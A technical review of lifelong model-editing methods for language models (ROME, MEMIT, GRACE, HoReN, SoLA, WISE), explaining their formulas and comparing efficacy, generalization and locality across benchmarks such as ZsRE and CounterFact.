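# Lifelong model editing: methods for thousands of sequential edits, and what they do to general ability and safety

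## What sequential editing is and why early methods failed at it

Model editing changes a trained language model's answers to particular prompts without retraining it. Each edit consists of a prompt and a target answer, and usually changes a fact. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, applies edits one after another to the same model while keeping the earlier ones. Methods from 2021 and 2022 handle one edit well but ruin the model after tens or hundreds. Researchers claim that newer methods handle thousands of edits, and that a few handle millions. They disagree about whether those edits last and whether the model keeps its general ability at tasks such as reasoning and coding, and its safety behavior, especially its refusal of harmful requests.

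### Why anyone edits a model

Cost is the main reason to edit a model rather than retrain it. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and some of it was wrong to begin with. Retraining from scratch to correct one fact is far too expensive (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). Plain fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on the new fact, is cheap but also changes the model's answers about other subjects. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on one false fact at a time. The model learned the new answer every time, but then got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong.

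Editing aims to change the targeted fact and nothing else. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wrote the results of the US elections of November 8, 2022 into GPT-J within days of the vote. Every edit succeeded, and 94% also worked on reworded prompts.

For example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and an edit is meant to change that answer to "Paris". The target is deliberately false because the model is unlikely to have favored it before, so a change to "Paris" must come from the edit. An edit works in only one direction, so a prompt that names Paris and requests a landmark there needs a separate edit.

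### A layer as a key-value store

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's state into a long vector. The second, W, turns that vector into an output, which the layer adds to the token's state.

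Editing methods call the vector that goes into W a key, k, and the vector that comes out a value, v:

v = Wk

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, and most editing methods build on that view. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key represents the tower and the value carries what the model has stored about it, including its location in Seattle. To change that location to Paris, an editor modifies the weight matrix W so that the same key returns a different value. But W has no separate row for the Space Needle. All keys share the same matrix, so a change made for one key can shift the values of others.

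To find which layer an editor should change, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name so that the model could no longer produce the fact, then put back the clean internal states a few at a time and checked which ones restored the right answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "Needle" of "Space Needle") recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. So the edit should be made in a middle feed-forward layer, at the subject's last token.

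### How ROME writes one fact and MEMIT writes many

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) came out of that tracing work. Before changing any weights, it computes a key and a value. To get the key, k₁, it runs the model on short random texts that all end in "Space Needle" and averages the keys at the last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, v₁, that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

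The last step writes the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that fits all the old keys and values as closely as possible, in the sense of least squares, under the hard condition that W′k₁ = v₁. The problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, with Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

Here v₁ − Wk₁ is the difference between the target value and the one W currently returns for k₁. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the old keys. The full set of old keys isn't available, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

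The same formula gives the edit's side effect on any other key k, whose value changes by Λ(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k). This change is zero only if k and k₁ don't overlap after C⁻¹ reweights the directions. The key for another Seattle landmark may well overlap with the Space Needle's, in which case that landmark's value shifts somewhat toward Paris. After one edit, the shift is usually too small to matter.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts in one operation. Stack the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of V₁, with the Space Needle as one column among a thousand. MEMIT then minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together, and the change to W is

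Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R contains the gaps for all the edits. C₀ takes the place of C and is multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. A larger λ disturbs the model less, but fewer edits succeed. MEMIT also spreads the update over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. At each layer, it divides the remaining gap equally among the layers still to be edited, then recomputes the keys before editing the next.

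*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as having the same objective, to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME imposes the new associations as an equality constraint, and MEMIT relaxes that constraint to least squares, which allows a closed-form solution for a whole batch of edits. The relaxation has a drawback, since Meng and colleagues found that for small numbers of edits, ROME's held up better under rewording than MEMIT's.

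As first published, neither formula has a term for earlier edits. C and C₀ are computed from a fixed sample of ordinary text. If edit 1 changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, nothing in either formula specifically protects that change when edit 500 is made.

### Batches, sequences and step size

That gap matters in sequential editing, where each operation starts from the weights the previous one produced. It is harmless in single editing, where each edit goes into a fresh copy of the model, and in batch editing, where a method makes many edits in one operation.

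Sequential and batch editing can be combined, so a count of edits is hard to interpret without the step size, which is the number of edits applied together at each step. A thousand edits can be a thousand steps of one, ten steps of 100, or a single batch. Correcting an error on the day it turns up requires small steps, because a large batch has to wait until enough corrections have accumulated.

### How researchers score an edit

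Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is how often the edited model gives the target answer to the edited prompt. Generalization is how often it gives that answer to a rewording of that prompt, such as "In which city does the Space Needle stand?" Locality, or specificity, is meant to measure how well the model keeps its original answers to unrelated prompts.

Most of the numbers come from two datasets. One of them, ZsRE, is a set of questions and answers. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows a sample item in which the edited question is "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and the target answer is "South America". (The island is in Antarctica, but the test only measures whether the model gives the target.) The item also includes a reworded version, "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", and an unrelated question about who gets the golden boot in a tie.

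CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to be harder, has 21,919 records with deliberately false targets. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. Its rewordings put an irrelevant sentence before the question, and its locality prompts are about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. and Mike Curtis, whom the model should still identify as linebackers after the edit.

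The datasets also differ in what counts as a success. On ZsRE, the target has to be the model's top answer, but on CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old answer. A badly damaged model that ranks the two answers at random will therefore score around 50% on every CounterFact metric, which can be as bad as a score near zero on ZsRE. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, ROME scored about that on CounterFact after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, with 50.2% efficacy, 50.4% generalization and 50.2% specificity. After 10,000 edits on ZsRE, it scored 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9% on the same metrics.

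CounterFact adds two scores for text the model generates freely. Fluency is the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in that text, and it drops when the text is repetitive. Consistency measures how closely the model's text about the subject resembles a reference text that fits the new target. Both can detect damage that efficacy does not, since a model can give the right one-word answer and still write gibberish, as a fine-tuned GPT-J did after 10,000 edits.

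Locality needs the most care because papers score it in two incompatible ways. Wang and colleagues measure how often the edited model gives the same output as the original on unrelated questions, so an unedited model scores 1.00 whether or not its answers are right. The other way is to count correct answers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a ZsRE specificity of 31.89% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 before any edits. Its appendix defines the metric as the share of predictions that stay unchanged, but an unedited model would then score 100%, so the figure must be accuracy. Suresh and Hariharan got the same 31.89% when they reran the experiment.

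The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. On the first scale, which measures how many unrelated answers stay the same, a locality of 0.32 means that about two thirds of them have changed. On the second, which measures accuracy, an unedited LLaMA3 scores 32%. Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, while the first score falls even when a wrong answer becomes right.

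ZsRE accuracy is also not very sensitive to spillover. As Meng and colleagues warned, its unrelated questions cover all kinds of topics, while spillover mostly affects subjects close to the edited one. In their single-edit tests on GPT-2 XL, every method they tried scored between 23.2% and 24.9% for specificity on ZsRE, against 24.2% for the unedited model. The scores differed much more on CounterFact's questions about neighboring subjects. The unedited model scored 78.1%, ROME 75.4%, plain fine-tuning 40.4%, and one version of MEND, a learned editor that turns an edit's gradient into a weight update, 5.5%.

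### What happened at 1,000 edits

Wang and colleagues tested the early methods on LLaMA-2-7B with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 ZsRE edits. They applied the edits one at a time, except where noted in the table. The average is the unweighted mean of efficacy, generalization and locality, with locality scored by whether the output stayed unchanged.

| Method | Average, 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | Efficacy at 1,000 | Locality at 1,000 |
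|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, one edit per step | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| DEFER | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

MEND, ROME and MEMIT all perform very well after one edit, but MEND loses most of its performance after ten edits, and the other two lose most of theirs after a hundred. Mistral-7B, the second model in the comparison, shows the same pattern. These results call for some caution because they come from a paper presenting a rival method, and ROME was never offered for large-scale use. But the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J had already found much the same limits, with MEND declining rapidly by six edits and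 ROME doing well up to ten but degrading from 32.

The two MEMIT rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same model and dataset and differ only in step size, yet one scores 0.03 and the other 0.65. Step size also explains how Meng and colleagues could report 98.9% efficacy for MEMIT after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, with specificity falling only from 83.5% to 73.7%, since they made all the edits at once.

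With steps of intermediate size, results depend heavily on the model. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 ZsRE edits to each of two models, 100 at a time. MEMIT reached 94.9% efficacy on GPT-J but 34.6% on LLaMA3, slightly below the 37.0% that LLaMA3 scored on the same prompts before editing. The MEMIT formula their paper gives for sequential editing includes the keys of earlier edits, a protection that the original lacks.

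An alternative to sequential editing is to keep batching, which means returning to the unedited weights and writing the whole list again for each new correction. On GPT-J, MEMIT took 7.4 hours to write a list of 10,000 edits, or about 0.9 hours with the new values already computed and stored, so this could be reasonable for some uses. However, it gives up immediate repair, which is the purpose of sequential editing, and results also get worse as the batch grows. On LLaMA-2-7B, the average fell to 0.59 at 2,000 edits and 0.53 at 3,000.

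### Forgetting and collapse

Methods with low averages can fail in quite different ways. DEFER, in the last row, leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It trains a small extra network to answer edited prompts and another to decide when to use the first. After 1,000 edits it gave the target answer only 3% of the time, but 74% of its answers to unrelated prompts were unchanged. This failure is forgetting, in which the edits are lost but the model otherwise mostly works. DEFER's locality had been only 0.27 at 100 edits, so the later rise probably means that the extra network was rarely being used by then.

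ROME, by contrast, has an efficacy of 0.01 and a locality of 0.00. At least for GPT-J, these scores reflect collapse, the loss of coherent output or of nearly all measured ability. When locality is measured as accuracy, 10,000 ROME edits cut GPT-J's correct answers to unrelated ZsRE questions from 27.0% to 0.9%. The accuracy measure is needed because a model that answered everything coherently but differently could also have efficacy and locality scores this low.

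Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, neither forgot most of its edits nor lost the ability to answer. After 1,000 edits, the model still gave 76% of the target answers, but 92% of its unrelated answers had changed. After just the first edit, 98% of them had changed.

Models edited by changing their weights tend to forget before they collapse. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. The score on neighboring subjects fell continuously, as it had under ROME, which is expected if every edit slightly affects other keys. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits under ROME as under MEMIT. MEMIT was also less prone to single edits that disable a model regardless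 of how many came before. Still, both methods ended in catastrophic forgetting. Successive updates also increase the norm of the weights, which is a suspected cause of collapse.

The two failures need different protections. Leaving the original weights alone, or changing them only in ways that don't alter the output for other keys, helps prevent collapse. DEFER shows that this is not enough to make edits last, because whatever stores the new facts can also fill up or overwrite its own contents. Methods therefore differ in where they store each new edit: in a codebook of keys and replacement values, in a side copy of a layer, in directions of the weight matrix that existing knowledge does not use, in the ordinary weights through normalized gradients, or outside the model.

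## Storing edits in a codebook and leaving the weights alone: GRACE

A codebook editor leaves the model's weights unchanged. It keeps a list of keys beside one layer, each with a replacement value, and intervenes only when an input lands close enough to a key. Every other input gets exactly the original output, including any refusal, no matter how many edits the list holds. ROME and MEMIT can't guarantee this, because each of their updates also shifts the values of any keys that overlap with the edited ones.

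GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) is the codebook editor that later papers usually compare themselves with. It needs only the prompt that went wrong and the correct answer, with no rewordings and no sample of the model's training text. Someone who finds a bad edit can look up its entry in the codebook, check which inputs trigger it, and delete it. In an edited weight matrix, a thousand corrections are added together. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Aging with GRACE* that this makes it hard to trace which edits someone has made, such as a bad actor's edits to make a model produce more hate speech.

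### How GRACE makes an edit

GRACE wraps one layer of the model. In the T5 and BERT experiments, this was the second feed-forward matrix, the W of ROME and MEMIT. Each codebook entry has a key kᵢ, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt, a value vᵢ and a radius εᵢ. When a new vector h reaches the layer, GRACE finds the nearest key, kᵢ, and applies this rule:

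output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and the layer's original output otherwise

A prompt has many tokens, so GRACE must also specify which one to use. In GPT-style models, it compares only the last token of the prompt and replaces the output only at that token.

To train a value, GRACE starts from a random vector and runs 100 steps of gradient descent on the loss for the target answer, with all the model's weights frozen. The learning rate is very high (1.0) because this one vector is the only thing that can change the answer.

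An entry added far from all the others starts with a radius of ε_init, which the user chooses. When an edit arrives, GRACE measures its distance d to the nearest key and compares d with εᵢ + ε_init. If d is larger, GRACE adds a new entry. If d is smaller, the two regions would overlap, and the next step depends on whether the existing entry already produces the edit's target answer.

Suppose the vectors are one-dimensional, a key is at 0 with radius 1, and ε_init is also 1. A new edit at 1.5 counts as near because its distance from the key is less than 1 + 1.

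- **Same answer: expand.** GRACE adds ε_init to the existing radius, which becomes 2. The entry now covers the new edit, and GRACE stores no new key.
- **Different answer: split.** GRACE sets the existing radius to half the distance, 0.75, and creates a new entry at 1.5 with the same radius and a newly trained value. The two regions now meet at 0.75.

An edit at 2.5 would have been far enough away to get its own entry with the full radius of 1.

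Splitting can stop an earlier edit from applying to rewordings it used to cover. A rewording of the first prompt that landed at −0.9 would have triggered the first edit before the split but doesn't afterwards, even though the edit itself hasn't changed. Expanding and splitting also complicate deletion. Removing an expanded entry undoes every edit that shares it, and removing one half of a split doesn't restore the other half's old radius.

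### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on models that are very small by today's standards. The first was a version of T5 with 60 million parameters, trained to answer questions. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits one at a time and then measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.96 on the edited questions and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on 1,000 questions from the model's original task. With plain fine-tuning, F1 ended at 0.82 on the edited questions and 0.56 on the original task.

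GRACE stored all 1,000 edits to T5 in 137 keys, equivalent to about 0.35% of the model's parameter count. Repetition in the edits made this compression easier. They were 200 questions in five wordings each, so each answer came up at least five times, and edits that share an answer can share a key.

The second model was a BERT classifier that sorts US Supreme Court opinions by topic. GRACE made 381 edits with 252 keys and raised accuracy on the newer cases from 0.55 to 0.82. But accuracy on older cases fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Since the weights hadn't changed, the codebook must have been changing outputs for older documents that needed no correction. The guarantee covers only inputs outside every radius, so a radius that is too wide can cause these errors.

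The third test came closest to present-day use. GPT-3 had written short biographies containing false sentences, and the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to produce the matching Wikipedia sentences instead. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability. After 1,392 edits with GRACE, perplexity on the corrected sentences had fallen from 132.7 to 7.14, while on ordinary web text it barely changed, from 15.98 to 15.84. With ROME, it ended at 103.82 on the corrected sentences and 30.28 on web text. GRACE needed 1,341 keys because almost every target was a different sentence.

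Longer runs on T5 went to 3,000 edits, with a set of rewordings held out for testing. Scores on these rewordings rose steadily as the edits accumulated, and rose more with a larger ε_init. A separate run of 5,000 edits left about 4,500 keys in the codebook, and the edited model took 1.32 times as long to answer as the unedited one. The delay didn't grow with the codebook, because the hardware compares an input with all the keys at once.

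As of 2022, the codebook looked very good, but the evidence that edits carried over to rewordings came from T5, whose encoder reads the whole question in both directions before the model answers. The GPT-2 XL test included no rewordings.

### Reworded questions miss the codebook

Wang and colleagues compared GRACE with WISE, their own editor, which keeps edits in a side copy of one layer, on larger GPT-style models. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE scored 0.93 for efficacy and 1.00 for locality, but only 0.08 for generalization. Its generalization score on Mistral-7B was 0.02. Reworded questions nearly always matched none of the stored keys, so the unedited model answered them.

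The average of the three scores masks GRACE's near-zero generalization. GRACE averages 0.67 on both models because its other two scores are nearly perfect. On LLaMA-2-7B, that average is higher than MEMIT's when MEMIT makes all its edits in one batch. Generalization on LLaMA-2-7B was already only 0.36 after a single edit, and it fell to 0.16 after ten.

A competitor ran these experiments, but others have found the same thing. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that after 2,000 edits, GRACE had the best locality of the methods compared but generalized poorly to paraphrases. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) measured generalization of 0.002 for GRACE on LLaMA-2-7B after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

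Part of the cause is the reliance on the last token's vector. GPT-style models are trained to predict the next token, so this vector mostly reflects what should come next and is a poor summary of the prompt's meaning. Two prompts can mean the same thing and end quite differently. Rizwan and colleagues give the example of an edit to the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" should trigger the edit, and "The twin city of Portsmouth is" should not. But the Portsmouth prompt shares almost all its words with the edited prompt, and its vector is often closer to the edited prompt's vector than the rewording's is.

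They call this lexical bias, and it persists even when the vectors are averages over all the tokens. They paired each of 500 CounterFact edits with one rewording and one irrelevant prompt that used similar words, then counted how often the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit. In the second layer, it was closer for about 10% of the edits in GPT-2 XL, 11% in LLaMA-2-7B and 46% in T5-small. The share was higher in the middle layers.

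A larger radius would cover more rewordings, but it would also cover the question about Portsmouth and answer it with Pittsburgh's twin city. The same trade-off appears in MELO, a codebook editor that retrieves small trained adapters instead of vectors. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, MELO scored 1.000 for generalization but 0.004 for locality, so practically every unrelated answer had changed. On CounterFact the scores were nearly reversed, at 0.020 for generalization and 1.000 for locality.

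GRACE can't keep a large radius. Wang and colleagues tried initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and generalization stayed low with all of them. With an initial radius of 500, practically every new edit falls within the radius of an existing key, and if its answer is different, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. After a few edits, the radii depend on the spacing between keys, and the initial value hardly matters. In a run of 15 edits, Wang and colleagues saw the radii shrink exponentially with repeated conflicts. Edits with similar wording sit close together, so they end up with the smallest radii, and a true rewording often falls outside them.

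### Codebooks that recognize rewordings

Later work keeps the codebook and changes how the editor compares an input with the keys. Rizwan and colleagues train a small network, called a projector, on pairs of prompts to move the vectors into a new space. For an edit and its rewording, the loss is the squared distance between them, which pulls them together. For an edit and an irrelevant prompt, or two unrelated edits, the loss penalizes only distances below a fixed margin, which pushes them apart to that margin. Each edit then gets its own radius, equal to the distance to its farthest training rewording plus a small allowance.

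After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-2-7B, PENME (Projector Editor Networks for Model Editing) scored 0.906 for generalization and 0.869 for locality, compared with 0.002 and 0.997 for GRACE. PENME's efficacy score of 1.000 is not very informative, because its codebook stores the answer as text and returns it on a match.

The projector requires rewordings of the edits and irrelevant prompts, which GRACE was designed to do without. In the main test, the researchers trained it on all the edits together, which is batch editing. For sequential editing, they also trained a projector on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then froze it. Generalization on CounterFact fell only to 0.818. On ZsRE, which the frozen projector had never seen, generalization was 0.792 and locality 0.716, compared with 0.966 and 0.987 for the version trained on those edits. A projector trained on one kind of question therefore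 works moderately well on another, but loses much of the locality that is the codebook's main advantage.

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) change how GRACE compares a prompt with its stored keys. They don't use a trained projector, so only the stored values need training, as in GRACE. They argue that GRACE's distance measure mixes a vector's direction, which reflects what the prompt is about, with its length, which varies with wording and other details. HoReN therefore averages the vectors of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length one. It does the same for the stored keys, so only direction counts. It then compares them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

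Before matching, HoReN moves the query slightly toward the keys it already resembles. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, a kind of memory in which a noisy input settles into the nearest stored pattern. If q is the query and the rows of K are the stored keys, the step is:

p = softmax(βqKᵀ)

q′ = normalize((1 − γ)q + γ · normalize(pK))

The softmax turns the cosines into weights that sum to one, and β, set to 20, makes the closest keys dominate. The new query q′ is mostly the old one, since γ is only 0.1. If a rewording resembles one key much more than the others, nearly all the weight falls on that key and the query moves toward it. An unrelated query spreads its weight over many keys and, according to Fang, Xie and Ran, barely moves. HoReN then accepts the best match if its cosine exceeds a threshold, which is 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and adds the stored value to the layer's output. HoReN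 has no radii to split. If a new edit conflicts with an old one, it adds an entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

HoReN takes this step only once, because repeating it would eventually pull every query, even unrelated ones, toward some stored key. With eight or more steps, locality on ZsRE dropped to about 0.07.

In an ablation on LLaMA-3.1-8B with 1,000 ZsRE edits, GRACE with the same averaging over tokens had a generization of 0.07, so averaging alone doesn't help. Scaling to length one raised it to 0.33, and the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. Locality stayed at 0.99 or higher throughout.

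The last jump is surprisingly large for such a small step. If a rewording has a cosine of 0.82 with its key and all the weight falls on that key, the step raises the cosine to (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1) / √0.9676, or about 0.852, just above the threshold of 0.85. The comparison kept the threshold fixed, so lowering it slightly might have produced some of the same gain.

HoReN's scores hold up over very long sequences, but they depend on the dataset and the model:

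| Model and dataset | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ZsRE | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ZsRE | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ZsRE | 50,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.91 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, WikiBigEdit | 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ZsRE | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The WikiBigEdit row matters most because its locality questions, unlike those in ZsRE, share subjects and relations with the edited facts. A codebook can score well on ZsRE without being tested on such closely related questions. On WikiBigEdit, HoReN changed more than a third of the answers it should have left alone. It still did much better than AlphaEdit, which edits the weights and had a locality of 0.17. Generalization was lower on GPT-OSS-20B because the researchers attached the codebook to an attention layer, since that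 model splits its feed-forward layers into many separate experts.

HoReN can handle paraphrases, at least for questions as simple as those in ZsRE, but it loses some of the locality that made codebooks attractive. In the same ZsRE test, GRACE still scored 1.00 for locality after 10,000 edits, but 0.06 for generalization.

The search also takes longer on larger models than the T5 experiment suggested. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with 1,000 edits, GRACE and HoReN both took 100 milliseconds per query, compared with 30 for WISE and AlphaEdit. Memory use grows with every edit too. HoReN's values take up about 4 million numbers for every 1,000 edits, so 50,000 edits would need around 200 million, plus the keys.

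### One module per edit

Other editors in this family store more than a single vector for each edit. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents SoLA, which gives every edit its own LoRA module, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. After training, SoLA freezes both the module and its key. Luo, Ran and colleagues chose this design because MELO, which groups edits into clusters, keeps moving the cluster centers, and they found that inputs retrieved the wrong module more often as the centers moved more often.

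Freezing everything also lets SoLA delete an edit cleanly. The unedited model answered "Hydra" when asked which constellation contains the star Nu Cancri, and after an edit it answered "Cancer". When the researchers deleted the key, the model answered "Hydra" again, while an edit whose key they had kept still worked. Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that users can undo GRACE's edits, so Luo and colleagues overstate SoLA's novelty when they describe it as the first reversible editing in the literature. SoLA does, however, avoid the complications that expanding and splitting create in GRACE.

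On GRACE's T5 test, SoLA did slightly better than GRACE, scoring 0.99 on the edits and 0.73 on the original task. The table in the SoLA paper swaps these two headings, so it lists GRACE's 0.96 as the score on the original task, where the unedited model reached only 0.72. But SoLA still uses the last token as its key and a very strict distance threshold of 0.01, so there is little reason to expect it to recognize rewordings in GPT-style models any better than GRACE does.

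Separate modules take up a lot of space, and *LadderEdit* (2026) compresses them. After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits, it reached 0.75 efficacy, 0.84 generalization and 0.98 locality. GRACE kept its efficacy and locality in that test, but its generalization fell to 0.28. LadderEdit's locality is far higher than HoReN's on the same dataset, but the results come from different experiments and may not be directly comparable.

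### Facts that follow from an edit

GRACE does not update other facts that should change as a result of an edit, a limit that Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged from the start and that better matching does not fix. For example, if a model gives swine flu as the latest pandemic in the US and someone edits the answer to COVID, the second-to-last pandemic should become swine flu, but GRACE leaves that answer unchanged. Fang, Xie and Ran list a similar problem for HoReN, which treats edits as independent and cannot combine several of them in one answer.

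A wider radius or a better projector would not help here and could make things worse, because the stored value was trained to produce one particular answer. If the question about the second-to-last pandemic matched the key, the model would most likely answer "COVID".

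## Storing edits in a side memory with a router: WISE and MEMOIR

A codebook stores one vector per edit, trained to produce one answer. Side-memory editors train weights, as ROME and MEMIT do, but store the changes in an extra matrix beside the original. A router determines for each input whether the model uses the extra matrix. WISE (Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows this design, and *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) changes how the extra matrix stores and retrieves edits.

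### The argument for weights

Wang and colleagues borrow terms from research on human memory, calling a model's weights its long-term memory and the vectors it retrieves while answering its working memory. They see a problem with storing edits in either one. Knowledge in the weights carries over to new wordings, but new edits conflict with what the weights already hold. Retrieved vectors avoid those conflicts but only fit the prompts they came from. A separate set of weights is meant to combine the generalization of long-term memory with the locality of working memory.

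GRACE's poor generalization is weak evidence for this view, since HoReN also stores vectors and largely overcame the problem on ZsRE with better matching. A test on longer texts provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues repeated GRACE's test of correcting biographies written by GPT-3, and after 600 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity on the corrected sentences was 3.12 with WISE and 9.34 with GRACE. The test used the edited prompts themselves, so poor matching probably didn't cause the gap. A single vector may be too small to store a long sentence.

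GPT-J was edited with short texts about 75 subjects and then tested on different text about the same subjects. The model passed a likelihood threshold on 37% of the new texts with WISE, 28% with GRACE and 21% without any edits.

### How WISE routes an input

WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix, W, of one layer fairly late in the model (layer 27 in LLaMA-2-7B). The copy, W′, is the side memory. Editing changes only W′. When a key k reaches the layer, the router computes a score:

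s = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

The score s is the distance between the two matrices' outputs for the same key. Before the first edit, the matrices are identical, so s is zero for every input. If s is above a cutoff ε, the layer returns W′k, and otherwise it returns Wk. Fang, Xie and Ran describe this choice as a separate decision for each token.

The router has no weights of its own, so W′ has to learn both the new answers and the difference between edited and unrelated prompts. WISE therefore adds a routing loss to the usual loss on the target answer. If the edited prompt scores sₑ and an unrelated prompt scores sᵢ, the routing loss is:

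max(0, sᵢ − 5) + max(0, 20 − sₑ) + max(0, 10 − (sₑ − sᵢ))

The first term penalizes an unrelated prompt that scores above 5, the second an edited prompt that scores below 20, and the third a gap of less than 10 between them. If the edited prompt scores 12 and the unrelated one scores 7, the loss is 2 + 8 + 5 = 15. The third term contributes to the loss only early in training, because the gap is at least 15 once the first two terms reach zero.

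WISE sets the cutoff ε to the lowest score that any edited prompt had at the time of its edit. The cutoff can therefore fall as edits accumulate but never rise. After one edit with an unusually low score, WISE routes more inputs to the side memory from then on.

Performance depends heavily on which layer holds the side memory. In layer 26, efficacy and generalization were about 0.80 and locality was 1.00. In the first and last layers, the router could hardly recognize edited prompts, and locality fell as low as 0.096.

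### Random masks and merging

Routing protects the original weights, but later edits can still overwrite earlier ones inside W′. To limit this, WISE divides the edits into shards, two by default. Each shard gets its own copy of the side memory, and a random mask selects the fraction ρ of entries that training can change. Wang and colleagues argue that training a whole matrix on a few edits leads to overfitting, and that putting too many edits in a small part of it makes them conflict.

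By default, ρ is 0.2. The matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has about 45 million entries, so each shard can change about 9 million of them. Because WISE draws the masks independently, the two shards share 4% of the matrix (0.2 × 0.2), or about 1.8 million entries, and leave 64% of it unchanged.

When both shards are full, WISE subtracts W from each copy and combines the differences with Ties-Merge, an existing method for merging models:

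1. It discards changes that it treats as redundant.
2. For each entry, it chooses the sign, positive or negative, that dominates across the shards.
3. It averages only the changes that have that sign.

If one shard raised an entry by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.1, Ties-Merge keeps the increase and discards the decrease. In a test with 100 edits in two shards, efficacy was 0.85 with Ties-Merge and 0.63 with a plain weighted average.

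Overlapping masks worked better than separate ones, even though two shards can conflict only in the entries they share. With five shards at a ratio of 0.2, efficacy after 1,000 edits was 0.64 when the masks had no entries in common and 0.73 when they overlapped at random. With two shards at 0.3, it was 0.76 without overlap and 0.79 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared entries act as anchors that keep the separately trained copies compatible enough to merge. They did not test this explanation directly, but in the best settings, about 3% of entries always belonged to every mask. Two masks at 0.2 come close to that figure, while five masks would each have to cover about half the matrix to reach it.

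### What WISE achieves, and what it costs

After one ZsRE edit to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 0.98 for efficacy, 0.92 for generalization and 1.00 for locality. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, it scored 0.77, 0.72 and 1.00, having lost almost a quarter of its edits. It still generalized much better than GRACE, and ROME and MEMIT failed almost completely in the same setting.

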